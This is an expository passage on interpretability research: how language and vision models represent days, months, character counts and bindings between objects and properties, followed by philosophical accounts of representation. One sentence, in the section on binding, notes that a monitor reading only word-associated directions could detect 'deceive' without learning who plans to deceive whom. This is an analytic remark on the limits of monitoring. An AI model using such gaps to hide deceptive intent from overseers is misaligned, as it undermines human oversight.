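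Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes, suggests testing for continuity by checking whether the representation of "midnight on Tuesday" falls between those of Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" moved Mistral 7B's representation of a day towards the previous day, and "very late" moved it towards the next. But a sum of a strong Tuesday feature and a weak Wednesday feature would also lie between the two days, so this result doesn't rule out seven separate features.

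### Adding months without turning the circle

These experiments show that models read the day from the circle, but not that they add by rotating it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that when Llama-3.1-8B is asked for the month six months after August, it instead turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February.

The month circle was present at the word "August", but the researchers couldn't reliably find one at the end of the question until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the model had combined the two numbers. When they copied part of the model's state from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied in the other direction, from a question about six months after August into an addition problem, it tended to answer 14 and never named a month. They had located the subspaces separately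 for each task, so the search procedure could not have learned to produce these transfers.

The addition itself uses other circles. The model represents a sum by its position in cycles of length 2, 5, 10 and so on. The sums 4 and 14, for example, share a position in all three of these cycles but not in a cycle of 20. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in the layer, that compute these positions. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the layer's other neurons cut it only to 86 per cent. The neurons for different cycles write to perpendicular subspaces, so the sum has a factorised code whose parts are mostly circles. The study covers only one model, and steering that model along these circles required an intervention ten times the normal strength.

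Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, trained the same model to bring these circles closer to their ideal shape, without training it on the answers. Accuracy on a harder set of month questions rose from 36.3 to 73.3 per cent, slightly above the 71.9 per cent from training on the answers. But copying only the improved circles into the original model raised accuracy to just 37.3 per cent, while copying the 16 directions that had changed most recovered most of the gain. Training on the circles had therefore improved something outside them, so its success doesn't show that the circles contain everything the calculation needs.

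### Counting characters along a curve

Some documents, such as old emails, break lines at a fixed width. To predict the breaks, a model must count characters, although its input consists of tokens of varying length. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. (A manifold, in this literature, is a curve or curved surface that a representation follows.)

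A network's average states for each number of characters in the current line, from 1 to 150, follow a winding curve, and it takes six dimensions to cover 95 per cent of their variance. A linear probe still recovered the number of characters with an R² of 0.985, so an accurate linear probe does not show that a feature is one-dimensional.

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons for the extra dimensions. The first is that a single direction with 150 distinguishable steps would need very large activations for the highest counts, while 150 perpendicular directions would waste space. A curve can keep neighbouring counts apart without either problem. The second is that the model has to compare the count with the line width. It does this with attention heads, which move information between positions according to how well two vectors match. If each quantity were a single number, the match would be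 their product, which keeps growing instead of peaking where the two are equal.

When character count and line width are represented as curves, an attention head can rotate one curve onto the other. The researchers found a head that aligns each count with a slightly larger line width, so it responds when the line is nearly full, whatever the width. The rotation raised the cosine similarity between the best-matching directions from about 0.25 to close to 1. This head's output is similar whether 5 or 17 characters remain, but other heads use different offsets, and the sum of the heads' outputs distinguishes such cases.

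Removing the six-dimensional subspace harmed predictions mainly where the next token was a line break. In one prompt, the line so far had 42 characters and the next word was "aluminum". Changing the model's state only within this subspace, by replacing the average state for 42 characters with the average state for another count, changed whether the model broke the line.

The last step is a clear case of factorisation. The model represents the space left on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, and adds the two components. A flat boundary can then separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, a boundary in three dimensions predicted line breaks with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

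### Finding a curve among other concepts

Gurnee and colleagues first noticed the curve through ten dictionary entries, each active over a range of counts. One covered roughly 35 to 55 and another 45 to 65. Someone who saw only the entries might think the model has ten separate features instead of one curve.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that SAEs often break curves into overlapping, redundant pieces. Different SAEs can divide the same curve in different places, which may explain some of the disagreement between their dictionaries. They also found that grouping dictionary entries by similar directions, as Engels and colleagues did, can fail to recover a curve. Bhalla and colleagues instead look for entries that tend to be active together or to exclude one another.

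Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, starts from a concept with known values, such as the year a song came out. The method, called the Manifold Probe, assumes that the state is a sum of a part that depends on the year *z* and a remainder **r** for everything else:

$$h = g(z) + r, \qquad g(z) = f_1(z)\,u_1 + \dots + f_k(z)\,u_k$$

An ordinary linear probe tries to predict the year itself. The Manifold Probe first finds the smooth function of the year, *f*₁, that a linear readout can predict best, then looks for a second function uncorrelated with the first, and so on. For a circle, it would find a sine and a cosine. Regressing the activations on each function *fᵢ* then gives its direction, *uᵢ*, and the sum of the products *fᵢuᵢ* traces out the curve.

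Modell applied this to Llama 2-7b, using 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020. Adding the point for a chosen year, taken from a three-dimensional version of the curve, to the model's state for a title made the model more likely to give a release date near that year. The effect was strongest around layers 8 and 14 and had disappeared by layer 20.

Someone has to name the concept before the method can be used, and the method assumes additivity instead of testing it. It also assumes the year is independent of everything else in the data. If the later titles were mostly films and the earlier ones mostly songs, part of the difference between films and songs would be included in the curve for time.

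### Two ways to get a circle

Representations of the months can form a circle in two ways, which imply different features. Prieto and colleagues distinguish *presence-coding* features, which indicate whether something is present, from *value-coding* features, which represent a quantity.

In the presence-coding case, the circle consists of the overlapping directions of twelve yes-or-no features, one for each month. A passage can mention several months at once, and if it mentions June and December, the network's state is near the centre of the circle. In the value-coding case, the network represents a single quantity, the time of year. The centre represents no particular time, and a point between two months represents a date between them.

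The presence-coding circle forms because the network has too few units to give each feature its own direction. Prieto and colleagues trained a small ReLU network on twelve features whose correlations ran in a cycle. The network arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six units, and in opposed pairs when it had six to ten. With twelve units, it gave each feature its own direction, perpendicular to the others.

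The circles in networks trained on clock arithmetic are value-coding. Accuracy was 94 per cent when only the sines and cosines were kept, and 3 per cent when they were removed. The same held for a network that had learned the compass direction from one American city to another. Its accuracy was 93 per cent with only the two map coordinates of each city, and 22 per cent without them. All pairs of cities occurred together equally often, so correlation couldn't have produced the map.

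Prieto and colleagues suggest telling the two cases apart by checking whether the shape matches how often the features occur together. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, show why this is difficult. When they deleted the statistics on how often months occur with one another, word representations built from the remaining statistics still placed the months in a circle, because the use of other words, such as "ski" and "beach", also varies with the season. So the absence of direct correlations between months doesn't establish that a circle codes a value.

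Interventions are a better guide, and they suggest that a model can read values from a circle that it didn't form for arithmetic. GPT-2 has a circle of days but can't add days, and Llama-3.1-8B has a circle of months but adds them as ordinary numbers. Both circles could have come from the statistics of text, and Llama could have learned later to read the month from its circle.

### What stops the units from growing

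These results favour a broader version of the factorised code, in which a unit can be a subspace with its own internal structure. Bhalla and colleagues call this an additive mixture of manifolds:

$$h = b + \sum_i g_i(z_i)$$

Here *zᵢ* is the value of factor *i*, and *gᵢ* places that value on a curve or surface within the factor's own subspace. The linear representation hypothesis is the special case in which every *gᵢ* places values along a single direction. Anthropic had already argued that it matters less whether features are one-dimensional than whether they combine by addition and whether a stronger feature is a longer vector. Shai and colleagues found subspaces for hidden processes, each containing a triangle or a disc of probabilities, and these also fit the more general version.

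But if a feature can have any number of dimensions, the claim is trivially true, because any code would count as factorised. For example, the 16-unit code for coloured shapes would count, with "coloured shape" as its single fifteen-dimensional feature.

Requiring units to be irreducible doesn't solve this. The 16-unit code is a mixture, so it would split into sixteen features, one for each colour-shape pair. The random 4-unit code would split into its four statistically independent units. Neither set of features matches the colours and shapes.

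Limiting the number of dimensions a feature can have rules out some of these cases. A factor with *n* values never needs more than *n* − 1 dimensions, so days and months could take up at most 17 dimensions in a factorised code, compared with 83 in a joint code for all 84 pairs. Continuous factors have no such limit, so researchers would have to choose one in advance. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) takes a similar approach with single directions, limiting both the total number of features and the number needed to describe any one input. Features with more than one dimension would require a third limit, on the number of dimensions in each feature.

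Having few dimensions isn't enough by itself, since the random 4-unit code has only four and is still joint. The component for a value must also stay the same when the other factors change. To test this, researchers could fit the circle of days on some kinds of sentence, then use the same plane and points to predict and change the model's behaviour on other kinds. Feucht and colleagues came close to this test when they used directions learned only from addition problems to change answers about months, weekdays and hours.

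Predictions made in advance also constrain the claim. Karkada and colleagues assumed that how often two months occur together depends only on how far apart they are in the year. From this they derived the position of month *m*:

$$\left(a_1\cos\tfrac{2\pi m}{12},\; a_1\sin\tfrac{2\pi m}{12},\; a_2\cos\tfrac{4\pi m}{12},\; a_2\sin\tfrac{4\pi m}{12},\; \dots\right)$$

The sizes *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on get smaller, so the first two coordinates form a circle and the rest add ripples. The same theory gives an open curve for historical years, which don't repeat. Both shapes matched word representations trained on Wikipedia and the internal states of language models. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to other symmetries and derives the sphere that other researchers had already found for stars and other celestial objects.

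Such a theory fixes the shape and the number of dimensions before anyone examines the network, so nobody can add dimensions afterwards to fit the data. But it predicts only how the months are arranged relative to one another. A network could arrange the months in a perfect circle in one plane for recipes and in an unrelated plane for news reports. Each circle would match the prediction, but the network would represent month and type of text jointly, not as independent features.

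## How networks record which property belongs to which object

A network can have a clean component for every colour and every shape and still fail to describe a picture with two objects in it. Suppose a layer adds up the components for everything in the picture. For a red square and a blue circle, its state is

$$h = u_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{square}} + u_{\text{blue}} + v_{\text{circle}}$$

If a network represents a scene by adding one vector for each property, a red square and a blue circle produce the same state as a blue square and a red circle. No later layer can recover from that state which shape was red. If *n* objects all differ in colour and in shape, there are *n*! ways to pair the colours with the shapes. Four objects allow 24 pairings, so the sum loses about 4.6 bits if all pairings are equally likely.

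Working out which property belongs to which object is called the *binding problem*, and people face it too. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) summarises the psychologist Anne Treisman's theory that people attend to one location at a time and join the features they find there. Without that step they are prone to *illusory conjunctions*, such as seeing a blue circle and a red square when the circle was red and the square was blue. Sentences raise the same difficulty, since "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same words. Fodor and Pylyshyn made such cases central to their 1988 critique of neural networks.

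### Ways to keep the pairs together

One unit for each colour-shape pair solves the problem, at the price of having no shared component for red. In 1990 Paul Smolensky proposed building the code for each pair out of two reusable vectors. In his *tensor product representation*, the code for a pair is the tensor product of a *filler* (here a colour) and a *role* (here the shape that has the colour), the same operation that gave the joint code for two coins. Let red be (2, 1), blue (1, 3), square (1, 1) and circle (1, −1). Then

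$$\text{red} \otimes \text{square} + \text{blue} \otimes \text{circle} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 3 & -3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 4 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Swapping the colours gives a different matrix, with rows (3, −1) and (4, 2). Multiplying the first matrix by (½, ½) cancels the circle's role and leaves (2, 1), or red, which is the square's colour. Multiplying it by (½, −½) gives (1, 3), or blue, which is the circle's colour.

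The tensor product code is a joint code, because red contributes a different matrix when paired with "square" than with "circle". If no colour vector is a linear combination of the others, and the same holds for the shape vectors, it is the one-unit-per-pair code in different coordinates. Its advantage is that a network can compute the code for an unseen pair from two vectors it already has. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) applies this idea to a network trained on Othello. Ordinary linear probes need a separate direction for each of the three possible contents of each of the 64 board squares, or 192 in all, while a tensor probe builds these directions from one vector per square, one vector per content and a shared map.

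The main drawback of the product is its size. Two vectors with 1,000 entries each produce a million numbers. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) describes much of the later literature as a bag of tricks for getting around this problem.

Wattenberg and Viégas also describe a method that uses fewer resources, in which each object gets a *slot*. If **x** describes the first object and **y** the second, the state is A**x** + B**y**, where A and B are fixed matrices that map the two descriptions to different directions. This code is factorised if we count "colour of the first object" and "colour of the second object" as separate factors. But the network needs a way to choose which object comes first, and every concept needs a direction in each slot. A sparse autoencoder would list these directions as unrelated entries, which Wattenberg and Viégas call "echo"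 features. Suppressing one could leave the same concept active in the other slot.

Transformers have slots of another kind, because they keep a separate state for every token. The network then needs a way to connect two tokens that belong together. It could add matching labels, called *identifier vectors*, to the states of both tokens.

### Swapping identifiers in a language model

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found such labels in the LLaMA and Pythia families of models. A typical passage stated that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the model had to name the city where one of them lives. Their hypothesis was that the states at the *k*-th person *e* and the *k*-th country *a* are sums:

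$$f_E(e) + b_E(k) \qquad \text{and} \qquad f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

The first term depends on the person or country, and the second is the identifier for the pair. To test this, they subtracted the first country's state from the second's in many passages and averaged the results. The terms that depend on the country should cancel out, leaving the difference between the two identifiers. Adding this difference to the first country's state and subtracting it from the second's should make the model swap its answers. They did the same for the people. The table gives LLaMA-30B's accuracy, scored against the original passage.

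| Identifiers exchanged | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Exchanging the tokens' encoded positions also had almost no effect, so the model was not simply looking up whichever country came after a name. The identifiers also worked across tasks. In passages with three pairs, identifiers estimated from a task about coloured shapes gave an accuracy of 0.71, compared with 0.88 for the task's own identifiers and 0.33 for guessing. However, Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task on which the model used a different mechanism.

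The additive form works only because the tokens have separate states. If the model added all four states together, the sum would contain the same identifiers regardless of who lived where, so the pairing would be lost again. Attention joins person and country by multiplying a vector from the question by vectors from earlier tokens to find a match. *Attention as Binding* (2025) describes these matching vectors as roles and the information that attention then copies as fillers. According to its analysis, the scheme works best when the roles are nearly at right angles to each other and attention concentrates on few tokens.

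### Longer lists and several relations

Later studies found that the identifiers mostly follow the order in which pairs appear in the text. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) describes work in which Llama-3-70B labels characters, objects and their states in this way, then follows a pointer back to the right token to answer a question.

In long lists, order alone is not enough to match properties to objects. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models on lists of up to 20 groups of related items. In a short example, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Tim. The researchers replaced the final token's state with the one from another run, where Ann came second and loved pie, and the question was about Ann. If the copied state carries a position, the model should answer "jam", from the second pair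 in the original list. If it carries Ann's name, the answer should be "ale", and if it carries a pointer to the answer itself, "pie".

All three mechanisms affected the answers. Position dominated at the beginning and end of a list, but in the middle it explained only about 20 per cent of the answers, and many errors were neighbouring items. On one task in Gemma 2 2B, a formula combining all three mechanisms matched the model's answer probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. Position alone scored 0.44, worse than treating every item as equally likely (0.50). To check that the third mechanism was a pointer to the answer and not the answer itself, the researchers replaced "pie" in the second run with "cod", which the original passage didn't contain. The model did not answer "cod".

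The identifiers can themselves be factorised. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) used passages in which each person had several attributes, such as a city of birth and a city of residence. In Llama 3 8B, the states at the city names formed a grid, with one direction for the person's place in the order and another for the relation's. Moving a state along the relation direction shifted the model's output towards the answer for the next relation, while disturbing a random subspace had little effect. Qwen3-8B had the same structure.

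A model can track which property belongs to which object without maintaining a complete description of the situation. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) finds that models asked about the contents of a box tend to collect the relevant statements when they reach the question, instead of updating a record of every box as they read.

Binding information also seems to lie largely outside the components that stand for words. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, studied how three language models represent who did what to whom. A linear probe on the full state could identify almost perfectly whether, for example, the doctor had treated someone or been treated, even for pairs of people that were not in its training data. When they restricted the probe to a small subspace built from directions that each make the model more likely to produce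 a particular word, it did worse than on a random subspace of the same size. Someone monitoring only those directions could therefore detect "model", "user" and "deceive" without learning who plans to deceive whom.

### Several items in a single vector

Sometimes a network must store a whole sequence in one state. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) used tensor products followed by a linear map to approximate the states of recurrent networks that copied or reversed six numbers. The approximations explained 94 per cent of the variance on average, and the networks still produced the right output 99.97 per cent of the time with these approximations in place of the real states. For simple sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", the same method explained over 90 per cent of the variance in models designed to produce sentence representations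 and over 60 per cent in general language models.

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) used the method to edit a language model's representations of sentences. After they moved "clever" from the subject's role to the object's, the model treated "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" as "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The formula also predicted the model's states for sentences with "scientist" as the subject, even when they had fitted it without any such sentences. This would not be possible if the network used an unrelated direction for each combination of word and role.

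A good tensor-product fit does not determine the geometry of the representation. For a fixed role, a tensor product followed by a linear map is a matrix applied to the filler, which is the slot code of Wattenberg and Viégas. The formula also covers the case where each role is a single number.

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found that small recurrent networks that had to repeat up to nine tokens recorded each token's position roughly by the size at which they stored it. For example, if token *a* is (1, 0), token *b* is (0, 1), and the network stores the first token at full size and the second at a tenth, then the sequence *ab* becomes (1, 0.1) and *ba* becomes (0.1, 1). To read the second token, the network first has to output the larger one and subtract it. Csordás and colleagues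 call this an "onion" representation because the network peels off one layer at a time.

Researchers tested three hypotheses by trying to change individual tokens in a network's stored state. The table shows how often the network then repeated the intended sequence.

| Assumed code | 64 units | 256 units | 1,024 units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A subspace for each position | 0.00 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
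| A subspace for each pair of neighbouring positions | 0.01 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| A size for each position | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

Editing by size also worked on the large networks, which do have separate subspaces, so its success alone doesn't identify the code. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) describes a more general problem with relying on successful interventions. In one of its experiments, a flexible nonlinear intervention scored almost perfectly throughout a network's training, whereas a linear one followed the network's actual performance more closely. The stronger evidence for the onion code is that both kinds of subspace failed in the small networks, and that probes could decode the sequence only by removing the tokens one at a time.

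Lee and colleagues count the onion code among the counterexamples to the strong linear representation hypothesis. The state is still approximately a sum, with one term per position, but all the terms lie in the same subspace, so the positions are not geometrically independent. Storing thirty possible tokens in nine positions would take 270 distinguishable directions if each position had its own, but the onion code needs only 30. However, it suits only recall in a fixed order, and nobody has shown that large language models use it.

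### Mixed-up colours and shapes

Vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input, often attach a property to the wrong object. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which such a model described scenes less accurately as more objects shared features. In another study it cites, a model shown a grid of patterns combined parts of two neighbouring cells and described "a triangle with an X inside". Showing the cells as separate images greatly reduced these errors.

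Huang and colleagues measured how much binding information the vision model DINOv2 retains. Each test picture contained 18 objects from a set of 64 colour-shape pairs. DINOv2 produces one vector that summarises the picture and one for each small patch. The last column below excludes what a readout could infer from knowing only which colours and shapes were present.

| Readout | Information about which objects are present | Beyond the list of colours and shapes |
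| --- | --- | --- |
| Summary vector, linear | 14% | 1% |
| Summary vector, quadratic | 45% | 38% |
| Summary vector, deep network | 49% | 42% |
| Patch vectors, attention | 92% | 94% |

A quadratic readout, which can multiply activations together, did nearly as well when it was restricted to comparing one colour projection with one shape projection, so colour and shape contribute to the code in a systematic way. But the code can't be a plain tensor product, because a linear readout could decode that. A code that stored a location label under each colour and each shape would fit these results, with "red" and "square" belonging together if their labels matched. The experiment doesn't test whether the model stores such labels, or whether it uses the information about which colour goes with which shape.

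When CLIP matches images with captions, it behaves as if it ignored which attribute belongs to which object. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) nevertheless finds that linear probes can recover these pairings from either its image states or its caption states. The paper attributes the failure to poor alignment between the two sets of states, and a learned linear map improves that alignment. The contrast with DINOv2's summary vector may come from differences in the models and scenes.

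Models that generate text can go back to the image patches. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) found that Qwen2-VL-7B first locates the relevant object and then uses the location to retrieve its colour and shape. When they swapped the location labels of two objects in the vectors that attention uses for matching, the model reported the other object's colour in 93 to 99 per cent of cases.

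The location labels were weaker when objects shared features. In grids of 16 objects, accuracy was 79 per cent when the objects were as distinct as possible and 59 per cent when they shared four colours and four shapes. Replacing the weak labels with an average one from the distinct scenes raised the second figure to 70 per cent. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) traces similar errors in a later Qwen model to overlap between the codes for different objects. When the model searched for a green T, it attended mainly to distractors that were green or were Ts. A factorised code represents objects that share features in similar ways, which helps with new combinations but makes familiar ones easier to confuse.

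### Components that stand for nothing in the input

A network can factorise both the properties of each object and the identifiers that keep objects apart. But a single vector that only sums colour and shape components can't record which colour goes with which shape. Colour and shape have to interact somewhere, whether in the state (as in a tensor product), in the step that assigns objects to slots, or in the attention that compares identifiers. Much of what looks like a purely factorised code in a transformer relies on attention for this, so examining one token's state at a time would miss the interaction.

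Identifier vectors also complicate the definition of a feature as a component that stands for a factor. They vary independently, because adding the same difference vector to the representation of France or Thailand changes only who lives there. But swapping the two people's identifiers and also the two countries' identifiers leaves every answer the same, whereas swapping red and blue throughout a scene would change its description. All that matters about an identifier is whether it matches another one, since it doesn't by itself describe the person or country it is attached to.

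The location labels in Qwen2-VL are different, since an object's location is a real property of the picture. The identifiers in text are harder to classify because they usually follow order of mention, which is also a property of the input. To test whether they represent order as well as pairing, one could exchange both sets of identifiers and then ask the model whom the passage mentioned first. If the answer changed, the identifiers would represent both. If it didn't, the model would not be using them to track order, even though they usually follow it. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that identifier vectors might not form clusters that a dictionary method could find, and an entry that did capture one would be hard to label from the inputs that activate it.

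## Philosophical accounts on which one state contains many representations

Swapping two identifier vectors in a language model changes the model's output about who lives in which place, although neither vector describes a person or a place. Whether such a vector counts as a representation depends on what makes any part of a state represent something. Philosophers studied that question in relation to thoughts and brains long before anyone asked it about transformers.

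These accounts start from the distinction between a representation's *vehicle* and its *content*. The written word "barn" is a vehicle whose content, as Shea (2018) notes in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, is a farm building in English and a child in Swedish, so the marks alone don't determine what they mean. Likewise, a pattern of neural firing might stand for a place while an animal navigates and for a past event while it remembers. Shea identifies vehicles by the physical properties that affect how the system processes them, and content depends partly on that processing.

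A *pluralist* account, as the term is used here, holds that one network state contains several vehicles, each with its own content. Few of the people whose arguments support this view use the label that way. Shea's "pluralism" is the idea that vehicles can get their contents in different ways in different systems. Williams and colleagues recommend "explanatory pluralism", the use of several overlapping models of one system for different purposes. *Frames of Discovery and the Format of Cognitive Representation* applies "monist" and "pluralistic" to accounts of the formats in which minds represent. Mallory comes closest to the usage here, arguing in *Formats of representation in large language models* (2026) that language models contain several kinds of vehicle. Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, describe this as a call to be pluralists.

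### Constituents that are present whenever the whole is

The best-known argument that mental states must have parts is in Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this *systematicity* and explain it by saying that both thoughts are built from the same constituents, arranged differently. A network with one unit for each whole thought could have either unit without the other. Training might happen to produce both, but systematicity in people does not seem to be an accident.

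The argument relies on a demanding notion of a constituent. In 1990 Fodor and Brian McLaughlin required that a classical constituent occur whenever the whole does, just as the word "John" is on the page whenever the sentence "John loves Mary" is. A unit that a researcher has labelled "John loves Mary" has no constituents in this sense, because only the label has parts.

McLaughlin's *Systematicity redux* presents the challenge as a dilemma. If networks can't explain systematicity, they are inadequate as a theory of the mind. If they explain it by implementing classical constituents, they aren't an alternative to the classical theory. Paul Smolensky and Tim van Gelder both tried to show that networks can explain systematicity without implementing classical constituents.

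Smolensky argued in 1988 that the constituents of a network's representations could be real without being exact or independent of context. Subtracting the pattern for an empty cup from the pattern for a cup of coffee leaves a pattern that represents coffee as it is in a cup, a hot liquid touching porcelain. The same subtraction for a tin of coffee would leave something more like dry granules. Such constituents are similar across contexts but not identical, so a code built from them is only approximately factorised. His tensor products, which multiply a filler by a role, came closer to the classical picture because they use the same filler vector every time.

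Van Gelder questioned whether the whole has to contain its parts at all. He distinguished *concatenative* composition, in which it does, from *functional* composition, which requires only general and reliable procedures for building the whole from the parts and getting them back. Gödel numbering, a way of coding formulas as numbers, is functional in this sense. Let John be 1, loves be 2 and Mary be 3, and use these numbers as powers of 2, 3 and 5:

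$$\text{John loves Mary} = 2^1 \times 3^2 \times 5^3 = 2250, \qquad \text{Mary loves John} = 2^3 \times 3^2 \times 5^1 = 360$$

Dividing 2250 by primes recovers every word and its position, although no part of the number is a token of "John". A network can also process codes like this without first extracting the words. In 1990 David Chalmers trained a network to convert compressed codes for active sentences directly into codes for passive ones.

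Fodor and McLaughlin objected that constituents that aren't there can't cause anything, and so can't explain why the system behaves systematically. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) notes that many models had appeared by then, but that it was generally unclear whether they met this challenge.

Their objection also raises a problem for additive codes. The state (3, 4) is the sum of (3, 0) and (0, 4), but it's also the sum of (1, 3) and (2, 1), and of infinitely many other pairs. If being a term in some sum were enough to make a vector a constituent, every state would contain every vector. Some further fact must distinguish one sum from the rest, and the obvious candidate is how the network later uses the state.

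### Shea's condition

Processing is central to Shea's account. A system has *task functions*, which are outcomes that it produces reliably in varied conditions and that evolution, learning, design or its own survival has reinforced. It produces these outcomes by using relations between its internal states and the world. For example, a firing rate may correlate with an object's colour, or links between cells may correspond to distances between places. A component represents colour if its relation to colour directly helps explain how the system performs its task. Each step of the processing also has to make sense given what the components represent.

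On this view, different components usually have different contents, since a computation that repeated the same content at every step would achieve little. Shea allows exceptions. The visual system, for example, has several representations of an object's location.

Shea describes an animal that has learned to catch moving objects, a case simplified from the primate visual system. One brain area responds to the colours of small patches of the scene and another to the motion of small patches. A third combines the two to compute how whole surfaces are moving, which works because neighbouring patches of the same colour tend to belong to the same surface. Shea finds distinct vehicles with distinct contents here, and this division affects what errors and damage disrupt. A mistake about local colour will tend to cause a mistake about the surface's motion. If signals travel only forwards, a mistake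 in the third area won't affect the colour signals. Damage to the motion signals for one part of the scene would leave the colour signals for that part intact.

A layer with a factorised code is more like another of his cases, a 2013 experiment by Valerio Mante and colleagues. Monkeys watched a cloud of moving red and green dots, and a cue told them whether to judge the main colour or the main direction of motion. Most of the neurons the researchers recorded in the prefrontal cortex responded to a mixture of colour, motion and other variables, as Hacohen and Vishne recount in *Neural Representations Without Original Content*. But the population's activity varied with colour along one direction and with motion along another, roughly perpendicular one. Both kinds of information were present whatever the cue, and the cue determined which one drove the choice.

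Shea counts a single vehicle here, so even the account that best fits factorised codes doesn't necessarily imply that they contain many vehicles. But Shea treats each of the vehicle's two dimensions as meaningful on its own. If the colour dimension dropped out, the motion dimension would still represent the dots as moving left. The same is true of the dance a honeybee uses to tell others where to find nectar, in which the angle gives the direction and the number of waggles gives the distance.

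Shea's condition is weaker than Fodor and Pylyshyn's. A range of colours can combine with a range of motions, but neither dimension is about the other, and nothing corresponds to the difference between John loving Mary and Mary loving John. Shea reserves that kind of structure for elements that express a complete claim only when combined. A network could therefore meet Shea's condition for colour and shape and still be unable to represent which shape is red.

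### Dimensions that belong together

Colour has three dimensions (hue, saturation and brightness), so a red component could count as one part or three. In *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors offered a way to decide. Two dimensions are *integral* if an object can't have a value on one without having a value on the other. For example, a tone that has a pitch must also have a loudness. Dimensions that aren't integral, such as size and hue, are *separable*. A *domain* is a set of integral dimensions that are separable from all others, so colour is one domain and size is another.

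Psychologists can test whether two dimensions are separable or integral by asking people to sort cards by one while the other varies at random. The irrelevant variation has little effect if the dimensions are separable, but slows people down if they are integral. Similarity judgements also differ. Suppose two objects differ by 3 on one dimension and by 4 on the other. If the dimensions are integral, the overall difference people judge tends to follow the straight-line distance, 5. If they are separable, it is closer to the sum, 7. Rotating the axes changes the sum but not the straight-line distance, so when dimensions are separable, people's judgements can reveal which axes they use.

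Gärdenfors also proposed that a natural property is a convex region of one domain, so if two shades are red, every shade between them is red too. Networks with linear readouts meet this condition automatically in their activation space, because the points at which one value outscores all the others form a convex region.

A network's analogue of a domain would be a subspace whose coordinates later layers use together and can use independently of anything outside the subspace. The circle of weekdays would qualify if later layers used its angle. Size and brightness would be separate domains if a later layer could use one and ignore the other, even in data where they count as one feature under the statistical test of Engels and colleagues. However, Gärdenfors's theory is about how people perceive and compare things, so it gives no reason to expect a network's activation space to have the same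 domains as human perception.

### Many kinds of vehicle, one simple format

Mallory's pluralism is more about the variety of vehicles in a language model than their number in one state. On this account, directions in the model's vector space and distances between vectors both have content. Attention heads make the distances available by comparing vectors. Vehicles also differ in *format*, or how they are organised. In a *nominal* format, relations between vehicles do not affect what they represent, as when a model gives its tokens arbitrary numbers. In an *analogue* format, the vehicles' arrangement mirrors an arrangement in the world. A format is *structural* only if the system's operations use relations between vehicles to stand for relations between things.

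Shea's *Organized Representations Forming a Computationally Useful Processing Structure* (2023) draws similar distinctions with everyday examples. Paul Revere's lantern signal, one if the British came by land and two if by sea, was nominal. If a brighter lantern had meant a larger army, the signals would have been *organised*, because similar signals would have stood for similar sizes, though no signal would have had meaningful parts. A map is structural because the distance between two points on it represents a distance on the ground.

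By these standards, a circle of months isn't necessarily a structural representation. Llama-3.1-8B represents months in a circle, but Feucht and colleagues found that it adds months by converting them to ordinary numbers. In that task, the model seems to use each month's position to identify the month, without using the relation between two positions. Evidence that the circle is a structural representation would have to come from another task.

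Mallory separates the dimensions along which a medium *can* vary from those to which the operations are sensitive. Only the latter belong to the format. This usefully restricts claims about features, but it doesn't make the features independent. For example, we could start with the code that has one unit for each of the sixteen coloured shapes and add an attention head that compares its states. The system would then have two kinds of vehicle and perhaps two formats, but still no component for red.

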